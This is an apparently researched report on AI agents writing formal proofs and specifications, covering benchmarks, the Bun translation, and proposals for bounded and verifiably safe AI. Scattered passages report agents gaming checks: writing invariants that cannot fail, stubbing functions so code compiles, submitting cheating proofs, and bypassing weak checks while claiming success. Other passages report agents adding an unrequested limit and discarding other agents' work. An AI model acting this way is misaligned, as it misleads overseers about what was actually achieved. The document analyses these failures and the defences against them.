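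Agents that finished a repository worked much as human verifiers do. In the 82 complete solutions, lemmas the agents had written themselves made up more than 70% of the typical proof, and in 80 of the solutions at least two specifications shared a lemma. Most agents settled on their code early and spent the remaining time on proofs, even when a change to the code, such as moving the new entry to the front of the ledger, might have helped. In five cases, though, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one. Every replacement was less efficient but still met the specifications, which, like the sorting specification at the start, didn't rule out inefficient code.

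These results date from mid-2026, and the time limit probably held back the two Claude models, which were still writing proofs when it expired. The benchmark also contains hardly any concurrent protocols, because their formal descriptions don't translate easily into a Lean project of moderate size, so it doesn't show whether agents could prove that the designs Amazon's engineers check are correct.

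### Larger projects

*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the team behind the proof language F*, reports that agents can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. The team dates this change to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside coding tools.

Kan gave Claude Opus 4.7 the lemmas of Iris, a logic in Coq for reasoning about programs with shared memory. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules and another 217 about parts of Rust's standard library. On a smaller project, it proved all 318 lemmas, while earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. But people had already chosen the definitions and stated the lemmas in a workable order. Iris is also public, so the original proofs may have been in the model's training data.

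The only direct estimate of savings comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), by Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet. In the project it describes, AI agents wrote security software, including encryption and secure internet connections, in Ada/SPARK, a language with an automatic prover. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations, and Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. For most of the software, however, the proofs establish only that no run-time error can occur. They establish functional correctness only for selected encryption routines, so the result can't be compared with the 20 person-years spent proving the functional correctness of the whole seL4 kernel. The estimate is also for supervision and may leave out the cost of running the models.

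*Lean Squad*, an automated workflow at GitHub, also chooses what to prove. It studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems about them with almost no human involvement. Syme (2026) reports that it proved more than 1,200 theorems on three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot's software. The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because an agent that picks its own theorems can raise the count with trivial ones.

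### Proofs about seL4

Researchers have also tested AI systems on the existing seL4 proofs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model with seven billion parameters to write and explain each step of a proof. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems drawn from all ten parts of the seL4 project. The previous best result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a language model with Isabelle's own tools, which repair rejected steps, rank partial proofs and prove remaining goals when the search stalls. This system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark.

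This result doesn't mean that such a system could do three-quarters of the work on a new kernel. Zhang and colleagues give the model the definitions and earlier lemmas that a theorem depends on, whereas the seL4 team had to discover those lemmas, change the specification when a proof failed, and prove invariants again after each change. The easier theorems also take far less effort than average. The proofs have been public since 2014, and although Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their own training data, they couldn't ensure that the underlying model had never seen them.

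### TLA+ models from existing code

Engineers at Amazon found that code drifts away from its TLA+ model because nobody has time to update the model. An agent could rewrite the model from the current code after every change. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents read the source code, write a TLA+ model at a suitable level of abstraction and add invariants for the model checker to test. Cheng and colleagues ran the agents on 48 open-source systems and report 249 bugs, many of them hard to find with existing methods.

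A model written from code includes the code's mistakes, so the definition of correct behaviour has to come from somewhere else. If an agent mistakes a bug for a feature, it will write no invariant against it. If it misunderstands what the system is for, it may write an invariant the system doesn't need to satisfy, and the checker will then report bugs that aren't there. Specula's agents therefore revise their specifications repeatedly as they learn more about the system. Cheng and colleagues give *reward hacking* as one reason for these revisions, meaning that an AI system passes its check without doing the intended work, for example by writing an invariant that can't fail.

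*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) concerns specifications written from a description in ordinary language instead of from code. There may be no code to compare the specification with, so the wording of the description matters more.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of a task whose completion can be checked, because a theorem's statement contains the whole requirement. A theorem makes no assumptions about networks or disks, and it doesn't matter how long its proof takes to run. To check that an AI system has proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, a person has to read a short statement and the definitions it uses, and the proof assistant checks the proof.

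In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent formalised this theorem in three weeks, using 25,000 lines of Lean. An earlier formalisation took dozens of people more than a year. He also describes how an AI agent completed the last steps of a Lean proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, a result for which Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal. Mathematicians had known for years that both theorems were true.

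Lean runs a public leaderboard for harder formalisation problems, where Axiom Math's prover leads with 264 solved. Visitors can read the formal statements and any public proofs, so they don't have to rely on the company's claims. A bug in the proof assistant could still cause it to accept a false proof. According to Lean (2026), a talk from June 2026, disagreements between independently written versions of Lean's *kernel*, the small part that checks every step, reveal bugs in them.

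A formal proof doesn't help if the formal statement differs from the problem people had in mind. A number is perfect if its divisors, excluding the number itself, add up to it, as 1 + 2 + 3 does for 6. Mathematicians have long asked whether an odd perfect number exists. If the formal definition mistakenly counts the number itself as one of those divisors, 1 becomes perfect, because its only divisor is 1. An agent could then prove in a line or two that an odd perfect number exists, and every proof checker would accept the proof.

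A misstated specification can also make an easy task impossible. CLEVER, the Lean benchmark, includes a programming exercise about the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Nobody knows whether the sequence always reaches 1, and the formal version of the exercise depends on the answer.

### Half the reference specifications were wrong

The Collatz exercise became known in May 2026 as part of a much larger problem. CLEVER has 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a formal *reference specification* written by a person. The agent must write its own specification from the English, prove it equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference.

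Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agents on all the tasks in the CLEVER benchmark: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The best agent completed 59 tasks under the benchmark's own rule, compared with one in the original evaluation, which used older models and a ten-minute limit. Most of the remaining failures occurred because 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

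More than half of the faulty references, 48, contained slips in the use of Lean. The most common was to write "and" where "implies" was needed. For a sorted list of length *n*, a correct condition is

> for every i: i < n − 1 ⇒ xs[i] ≤ xs[i + 1]

The faulty form would be

> for every i: i < n − 1 ∧ xs[i] ≤ xs[i + 1]

This requires every whole number *i* to be less than *n* − 1, which is impossible, so no program can meet it. Another 21 references are based on misreadings of the English description.

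An agent can't prove that a program meets an impossible specification, but it can do so for one that is too weak without noticing the problem. Claude Code wrote programs and proved that they met faulty reference specifications on 34 tasks, Codex on 33 and OpenHands on 24. Proving programs exposed only about half of the faulty references, and comparing specifications exposed most of the others.

The two strongest agents proved a program correct on 70 and 72 of the 78 tasks where the reference was sound. Claude Code also wrote specifications it judged valid for 159 of the 161 tasks. Sosso and colleagues inspected its judgements and found them reliable, but this count is still less certain than the proof counts because it depends on judgement.

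### Files that only look verified

Codex with GPT-5.4 did well on CLEVER but poorly on Stanford's *VeriBench*, which gives the agent more freedom. VeriBench consists of 884 Python programs. The agent must translate each into Lean, decide which theorems to state about it, and prove them. A language model then estimates how much of a reference set of theorems the agent's theorems cover.

Every file that Codex produced compiled, but only 24% of its theorems had a proof without "sorry", and its theorems covered about 10% of the reference. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 11% and 10%. Stanford concludes that agents have more trouble stating the right theorems than finding proofs. The scores also depend on how they are measured. In a separate test, automatic judging agreed only moderately with human raters, and Stanford reports that the reference files still contain many placeholders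 of their own. Even so, the contrast with CLEVER is plausible, because CLEVER's agents fill in a single specification with a fixed form, while agents in VeriBench have to decide which properties of a program are worth stating.

#### A verified compression library that crashed

Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. According to de Moura, the main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. The theorem applies only to data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, a limit the agent chose without being asked because it made the proof work.

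The theorem also omits much that users expect. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The evidence that the Lean version produces zlib's format is that it passed the existing test suite.

The blog kirancodes later reported a crash in the converted library, *lean-zip*. A 156-byte ZIP file can have a header that gives the size of its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory and fails. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the real one. The module that reads these headers had no theorems, so the proofs about compression were correct but did not cover the code that crashed. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in similar places, where verified code meets unverified code.

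### How people guard against a wrong or empty statement

De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true of a complete proof of the right statement, but agents do try to satisfy the check in other ways. In Vero, graders rejected a submitted proof as cheating for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved. Philipp reports that when checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and claimed success.

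#### Auditing what the proof relies on

Ye and colleagues copy only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh project, so any changes the agent makes to the specification have no effect. They reject any proof that uses an axiom outside a fixed list. They also check for misuse of a Lean feature that lets a programmer attach separate executable code to a definition. An agent could define a function as "whichever output meets the specification", which makes the proof easy but can't run, and then attach code that does something else. The proof would be valid but would not apply to the code that users run. To find such cases, Ye and colleagues use a set of rules, which give everyone the same verdict, and a language model, which adds some judgement to the check.

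#### Trying the specification on wrong programs

VeriBench includes a function that copies data into a block of memory and should refuse if the data don't fit. A version that never refuses passes all the unit tests but fails the theorem that every successful copy fits. Writing wrong programs like this on purpose shows whether the specification rejects them. A function that always refuses is also wrong but satisfies the theorem, so a second theorem has to require the copy to succeed when there is room.

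Testing a specification finds only the errors that the tests reach. Sosso and colleagues mention an earlier study that tested CLEVER's reference specifications automatically and flagged 18 of them, compared with 80 in the later audit.

#### Proving two specifications equivalent

If two authors formalise the same description independently and an agent proves the results equivalent, a slip by one of them should come to light. CLEVER uses this idea, with a theorem that amounts to

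> for every program f: (f meets P on every input) ⇔ (f meets Q on every input)

Here *P* and *Q* are the two specifications. If no program can meet *P* and none can meet *Q*, both sides are false for every *f*, so the theorem holds even if the specifications have nothing else in common. Claude Code proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest ruling them out by asking for a program that provably meets each specification.

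Checking equivalence also misses mistakes that both authors make, and it fails when they make different but reasonable choices. On 13 tasks, the agent's specification differed from a sound reference, but both were reasonable readings of the English. Most of these differences concerned unusual inputs, for example whether a function must do anything in particular with an empty list. The ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list would cause the same problem.

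#### Proving that a specification is impossible

In Vero, an agent may submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. Ye and colleagues report that this exposed errors manual review had missed. They add that the method can't show a specification is right or complete, because a specification that every program meets would also pass this check.

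#### Reading by people

Somebody still has to read the formal statement. CLEVER shows how unreliable that is, since people wrote its reference specifications and half were wrong, even though each task is a single short function. The audit worked better because the readers had a specific complaint to check, often with a counterexample. Having an agent argue that a specification is wrong and a person judge the argument may be a better use of human attention than having the person read the specification without such guidance. Philipp also needed human review of specifications, along with tests against known answers and other manufacturers' software, for defects the prover could not detect.

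### Has specification become the bottleneck?

In his blog post on AI and proofs, Kleppmann predicts that as AI systems automate proofs, the hard part will become defining the specification, since people will still need to know whether the proved properties are the ones they cared about. He thinks this is progress, because writing a specification is much easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. Agents could also translate between formal and ordinary language, and although subtleties might be lost, he thinks that risk is manageable. De Moura expects specification to become the core discipline of engineering. As a shortcut, he suggests that people and an AI system write a slow program that is obviously right, and that the AI system then write a fast one and prove that the two agree. Amazon's ShardStore team used simple reference models in a similar way, but with random tests instead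 of a proof.

De Moura leads the development of Lean, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the results on small functions support the claim. Agents prove more than 90% of the tasks that have a sound specification, and most of the remaining problems on CLEVER came from the statements.

The claim is premature for larger systems. Every agent failed on ten of Vero's 43 repositories, although the agents started from finished specifications that people had reviewed. Proofs also have to be maintained as the program changes. Tweag (2026), a software company that tried language models on formal proofs, calls this maintenance one of the biggest costs. It was impressed that the model could add a missing lemma in another file by itself, which older automation doesn't do. Neither Vero nor the single-function benchmarks test maintenance, so there is little evidence on how well agents handle this work,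 which took the seL4 team up to two person-years for a single change.

Specifications may also be harder to get right than they seem. The seL4 team wrote its abstract specification quickly but had to revise it many times during the proof. De Moura makes the related point that wrong assumptions show up as statements nobody can prove. People doing the proofs find these problems one at a time and decide how to handle each. An agent may instead adjust the program until the proof succeeds, or add a limit nobody asked for, as Claude did with zlib. A team that delegates the proofs would therefore need the agent to report every such choice and someone to read the reports.

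Agents can also draft the specifications, as *Lean Squad* and Specula do. The shortage would then be of people who can read a formal statement and have the authority to approve it. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains decisions about values. He thinks that writing these decisions down formally makes them easier to audit, and that AI systems can explain them in plain language to people who don't read Lean. But an official who relies on such an explanation to approve a specification is trusting text that no proof assistant has checked.

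## Which AI tasks share these features

People usually ask AI systems for work in ordinary language, then judge the result themselves. The eight features of the industrial cases help predict where a check could replace that judgment. The table applies them to eight kinds of AI work, ordered roughly from most to least specifiable.

| Task | Features from the industrial cases | What people could specify | What stays a matter of judgement | Check in use today |
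|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Nearly all: no environment, and a short statement that never changes | Everything required of the proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one | A proof assistant |
| Translating code that has a reference version | Stable requirements, because the old program settles most disputes | The same outputs for the same inputs | Which old faults to keep, and whether people can maintain the new code | The old program's tests |
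| Speeding up code whose results must not change | The same, plus a target that anyone can measure | The same results in less time | Which workloads count, and how much complexity is acceptable | Tests and a timing script |
| Designing a protocol | Discrete states and a short specification | Safety and liveness under listed failures | Which failures to list, and what to promise customers | A model checker, on finite models |
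| Building a product feature | Someone with authority, but unstable requirements | Parts of it, such as who may see which data | Whether users wanted this, and whether the code suits the project | Tests and human review |
| Doing research | Few: an unknown environment and no settled authority | That the code runs and the numbers can be reproduced | Whether the work answers the question, and whether the answer matters | Expert reviewers, who often disagree |
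| Advising a person | Someone with authority, who may change their mind | Limits, such as a maximum dose | Whether the advice suits this person | Ratings by users or experts |
| Running a service without an end date | Depends on the service: many for a metro line, few for a company | Conditions that must hold at all times | How to trade goals off, and when to change the conditions | Monitoring, and checks on single actions |

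These kinds of work overlap, since a research project includes a lot of ordinary programming and most product features contain some part that a test can check. Whether a task can be checked depends largely on how finely people divide the work.

### Translating a program: Bun's move from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing them. The original version had 535,496 lines of Zig, in which programmers must arrange for memory to be released. Bun's developers sometimes released it too early, twice or not at all, so the program crashed or used more and more memory. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought the project in December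 2025, and the agents mostly ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The translation took 11 days, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

Bun's existing test suite made this possible. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and run Bun from outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux the suite has more than 60,000 tests, which check 1.39 million conditions. Sumner merged the new version into the main project once every test passed on all six platforms. He says the team didn't skip or delete any, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

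The agents worked through 1,448 files. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning. In another round, agents used about 16,000 compiler errors as a list of jobs.

Agents could cheat on the intermediate goals more easily than on the final one. When Sumner asked for every part to compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with *stubs*, which have the right name but do none of the work. A program full of stubs compiles, just as an empty list counts as sorted. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours.

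#### What the tests missed

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, an assertion in Bun's Zig code also added a file to the list of files to reload while a developer edits a web page. Zig runs the code inside such an assertion, but the Rust version that users install leaves out the whole line. Reloading therefore broke for users in some projects, although it still worked in the Bun developers' own builds.

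In another case, an agent left a placeholder number where the original had a much larger one. As a result, Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million. Some real projects reached that limit, but none of the tests had.

The old program wasn't an ideal specification either, because somebody had to decide which of its behaviors were requirements. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that the old one still has. After building the same small project 2,000 times in one process, the old version occupied 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The two versions therefore could not be proved to behave identically in every respect, including memory use. One existing test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version failed this test because it needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully.

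Nearly all of this evidence comes from Sumner, whose employer sells the model. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, independently found 563 names of Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, confirming that it includes the Rust version. This shows that people use the translation but provides little evidence of its quality. The count of 19 also includes only regressions found by July, before the first full release of the Rust version.

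Another case besides Bun is the browser project Ladybird, which moved its JavaScript engine to Rust with AI help. Willison quotes its founder, Andreas Kling, as saying they started with parts that were relatively self-contained and had extensive tests.

### Speeding up a program

Willison observes that an agent can act on the goal "make it faster" once it has a script that measures speed. He describes a pattern in which the agent thinks of many possible improvements and tries them one at a time. Like sorting, the task needs two conditions, because a program that skips the work can pass a check of speed alone, and a program that is no faster can pass tests that check only results.

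Measured times also vary between runs. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect on speed and times each version once. About 50 will look slightly faster by chance, and an agent that keeps them all will complicate the program and report speedups that aren't real. Repeating the measurements and requiring a minimum gain reduce this problem, but somebody has to choose the number of repetitions, the minimum gain, and the workload to measure. The workload matters because a program tuned for small files may get slower on large ones.

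Protocol design can have a firmer check, because an agent can run TLC on each optimisation it proposes, as Amazon's engineers did. But the agent can't use TLC to decide which failures to include in the specification.

### Building a feature: when the tests are the specification

The old program's behaviour isn't enough to show whether a new feature is correct. Developers usually write tests along with the feature, and researchers have used such tests to score AI agents. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code as it was before a change and the description of a problem that users reported. Its solution counts if it passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code, and others check that nothing else has broken.

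OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this check. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and 500 were kept. For the audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions, and in 18.8%, they checked for things that were not in the description.

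One of the too-narrow tests is for a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The user asked for "something like" a certain label in the output. The original developer put part of the solution in a function called *get_annotation*, and the tests load that function by name, so a solution that produces the right diagram but names the function differently fails before any test of the diagram runs. In another problem, the original developer fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

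These specifications are too strong. In a proof, that error tends to show up because the proof gets stuck, but a benchmark records it as a failure of the agent. OpenAI explains in a separate article on coding evaluations that developers write such tests to validate one particular change, not to set a standard for every possible solution.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which a model had often failed and which are therefore more likely to have bad tests. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 would be faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, had earlier put the share at 5 to 10%. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

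OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, *edit_only*, that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a recollection of the release in which the parameter appeared. The tests give the same result no matter who runs them, but in such a case a pass is partly due to the model remembering the answer.

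#### Work that passes the tests and still isn't accepted

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) deals with the opposite error. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 solutions by AI agents and decide whether they would add the code to their project. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them who had written each solution.

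The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human solutions. METR scored models relative to that rate, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. By this measure, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed all the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

Style can be partly specified, and many projects already run tools that enforce their rules. Inconsistency among maintainers is a harder problem. If they accept only 68% of the work that maintainers once accepted, there is no fixed standard for a test to capture. METR found that reviewers considered most of the rejected human work nearly good enough, so the disagreement was mostly about small shortfalls.

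METR's figures come from models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Each model had a single attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. METR says the result doesn't show a limit on what agents can do. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints.

METR found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, where more than a third of the problems had tests that were too narrow. Part of the explanation must be that OpenAI chose its problems for their difficulty. METR also counted a rejection as wrong only if a maintainer would have merged the solution, whereas OpenAI's engineers asked whether it worked. Maintainers would reject plenty of working code, so METR's method would miss many cases that OpenAI's would count.

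### Doing research

Researchers usually can't say beforehand what would count as an answer to their question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 a question, six days, $3,000 for model use, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

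The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The reviewers still gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

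Kirgis and colleagues also gave each agent access to AI reviewers. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For instance, it pointed out that six failed signals don't rule out a seventh. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else.

Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues concede. The record therefore doesn't show that research already has a check that developers can train agents against. Human review is also inconsistent. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Monperrus points out that review is also hard to scale, because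 an AI system writes a paper in minutes and a reviewer needs hours to read it.

Part of the task was fully checkable. The instructions gave the agents NeurIPS's nine-page limit, but both papers ran onto a tenth page. A script that rejected longer files would have enforced the limit.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers to the same question and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues add that they don't know how much of AI research is open-ended. Much of it is improving a fixed metric, such as a model's training speed, and in the studies they survey, agents often beat people at that.

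### Giving advice and running things indefinitely

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to take a job in another city. That person gets to decide what counts as good advice, but may judge the advice differently a year later and will never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Experts can grade the answer, but their grades will depend partly on what they would do themselves.

Some parts of giving advice can be formally specified. A system that helps patients with their medicines could check every dose it mentions against a table of maximum doses, which a pharmacist could approve once. This check would catch doses above the maximum, but it wouldn't help a patient decide whether a treatment is worth its side effects, and a system that never mentioned a dose would pass it.

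A service without an end date is never finished, but invariants, which engineers used for Line 14 and Amazon's storage, can also be checked for some services an AI system might run. If the system handles a shop's refunds, a program can block any payment above 100 euros that lacks a manager's approval and check that no order is refunded twice. These checks don't show whether customers are treated well, and the shop's owner will want to revise the standard for good treatment as the business changes.

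### Are checkable tasks the ones AI masters first?

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that AI systems will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the observation that a sudoku takes long to solve and seconds to check. Developers can turn such a check into training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and a score strengthens whatever worked. Wei names five properties that make a task easy to train on:

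1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one takes seconds.
3. Many can be checked at the same time.
4. The check follows the quality of the solution closely.
5. Solutions can be ranked, and not merely passed or failed.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025. In the excerpt that Willison (2025) quotes, he asks how far an AI system can practise a task, which requires being able to start again, make many attempts, and reward each one automatically. In the full post, which MarketNews reproduces, he writes that older software easily automates what people can specify, while trained models easily automate what people can verify. He thinks this explains why progress is so uneven, with mathematics and code far ahead of tasks that need strategy or common sense.

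Traditional programmers must specify every step, but a model in training needs only a score for the result. Formal specification, as used in Line 14 and seL4, is one unusually reliable way to produce that score.

#### The evidence for and against

The ranking in the table fits the argument fairly well. Agents prove theorems, translate programs that have good tests and improve scores on fixed measures, but they did badly on open-ended research. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents did better at engineering, where a computer reports errors at once, than at choosing what to try.

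But the law is hard to refute as Wei states it. It covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so if AI fails at a checkable task, that task could always turn out to be impossible. Vero is a mild counterexample for now, because a proof assistant checks the work and every agent failed on ten of its 43 repositories. Wei would presumably answer that agents will succeed on those soon.

What people measure is also biased. Wei notes that a benchmark without a quick, objective check would struggle to become popular. Rapid progress on benchmarks is therefore partly progress on the tasks that suit them, and progress elsewhere, slow or fast, goes unrecorded. AI systems have become much better at conversation and summaries, which meet few of the five conditions. Karpathy attributes such skills to imitation, or to generalisation that nobody can count on.

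The tests in SWE-bench Verified are fast, run in parallel, and give everyone the same result, but they accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones. METR found that scores on these tests overstated the share of solutions maintainers would accept by 24 percentage points on average. It also found signs that the gap was growing by about 10 points a year, which would mean models were improving faster at passing the tests than at writing code maintainers would accept, but this finding depends on which models are included.

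Industrial engineers focused on Wei's fourth property, a close match between check and quality, but he treats it too lightly in one of his examples. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that a photo appears, but engineers need a different kind of check to find out whether the photo survives when failures and recoveries overlap with other work, as in the 35-step sequence that TLC found in DynamoDB.

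Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* separates two cases that the law combines. In the first, the task someone wants done can itself be checked, as with a program that comes with tests. In the second, only related training problems can be checked, such as competition problems with an answer key, and the model then works on problems that have no key. Training can tolerate some random error in scoring because the errors average out over many attempts, but a customer accepting one finished job can't rely on that averaging. So a model might become good at research by practising on checkable problems, and people would still have no way to check any particular paper.

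### Drexler's case for bounded services

If checkable tasks are easier both to train for and to accept, one could build AI to do mostly such tasks. K. Eric Drexler made a version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could consist of many services, each delivering a limited result with limited resources in a limited time, rather than a single agent with long-term goals of its own. Developing new services would itself be a service. A translation system, one of his examples, may need to know a great deal about the world, but its task ends when it returns the text.

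The usual objection is economic. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that systems that act by themselves will outcompete systems that wait for a person to approve each result, because people are slow and because a system that acts can learn from the consequences. On this view, customers will ask for the unbounded version even if the bounded one is safer.

A system can run continuously without having an unbounded task. Line 14's engineers, for example, only had to specify one cycle of the section computer's calculation. Refunds can be specified the same way, one payment at a time.

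The DynamoDB failure also shows that narrow components need clear interfaces, and that the worst problems may come from how components interact. The planner and enactors had small, separate jobs, but their interaction emptied the record that customers relied on. A large collection of bounded AI services would have many more such connections, and checking each service separately would not reveal how they behave together.

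Bun's translation closely resembled Drexler's picture. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, in which each agent had a small job and other agents reviewed its work, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the outputs and correcting the process. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents one large question and six days, and these agents did worse, though the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

However, a bounded task doesn't limit how an agent carries it out. Minutes into the first full run, the agents translating Bun began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Later, heavy tests threatened to use up the machine's resources. Asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, so he had the operating system cap the memory and processor time that each test run could use. Even so, the machine ran out of disk space, which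 he hadn't thought to cap, and crashed several times.

### Specifying limits when the task can't be specified

Sumner's caps didn't depend on whether the translated code was any good. Nor does seL4's integrity theorem depend on what user programs are for, because it restricts only what they can change. The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal extends this idea from memory to the outside world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts:

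- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof may concern probabilities. One way to write the guarantee is

> for every m in M: P_m(harm before time T) ≤ ε

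Here *M* is a set of descriptions of the world that people consider possible, *P_m* is the probability of harm if description *m* is true and the AI system acts as planned, and ε is the largest risk people accept. Using a set allows for uncertainty about which description is right.

A toy example shows how this could work without a specification of the task. An AI system controls the water flowing into a tank that holds 100 litres, and its owner wants it to buy water when water is cheap, in ways nobody has written down. The world model is that between 2 and 5 litres flow out every minute. A small program, the gatekeeper, allows an inflow of *u* litres in the next minute only if

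> level + u − 2 ≤ 100

At a level of 95 litres, the gatekeeper allows up to 7 litres. By the same reasoning as for invariants, the tank never overflows, whatever the AI system chooses, and the gatekeeper can be proved correct in a few lines. But it doesn't check whether the AI system buys water well, so a system that never opened the valve would pass.

If the outflow pipe blocks, the world model is wrong, and adding 7 litres to 95 brings the level to 102. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models to be imperfect, and designs of this kind often add a monitor that compares the world with the model and switches control to a simple backup. Suppose the gatekeeper uses a limit of 97 litres instead of 100. With the pipe blocked, the level can then reach at most 99 after a minute. The monitor detects a level that should be impossible under the model and shuts the valve. The margin works because the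 designers considered blocked pipes and because the tank fills slowly.

#### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the proposal's weak point is its world model. Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to physical things only as far as the model describes those things accurately. Dickson argues that we are not close to having an adequate model for the dangers people most want to exclude. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will "produce nothing that could cause a pandemic" would require a model of how any possible sequence would affect human bodies and spread between them. It would also require accurate, up-to-date measurements of the actual state of the world.

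Supporters reply that the guarantee needn't be perfect to be useful. Engineers already certify aircraft and bridges using models that are wrong in some details, and they allow safety margins to make up for it. A limit can also be stricter than necessary. For example, the DNA machine could refuse any sequence that people haven't approved. This would require no model of the human body, but the machine would also refuse much harmless work. AI systems could help write the models, with people reviewing them.

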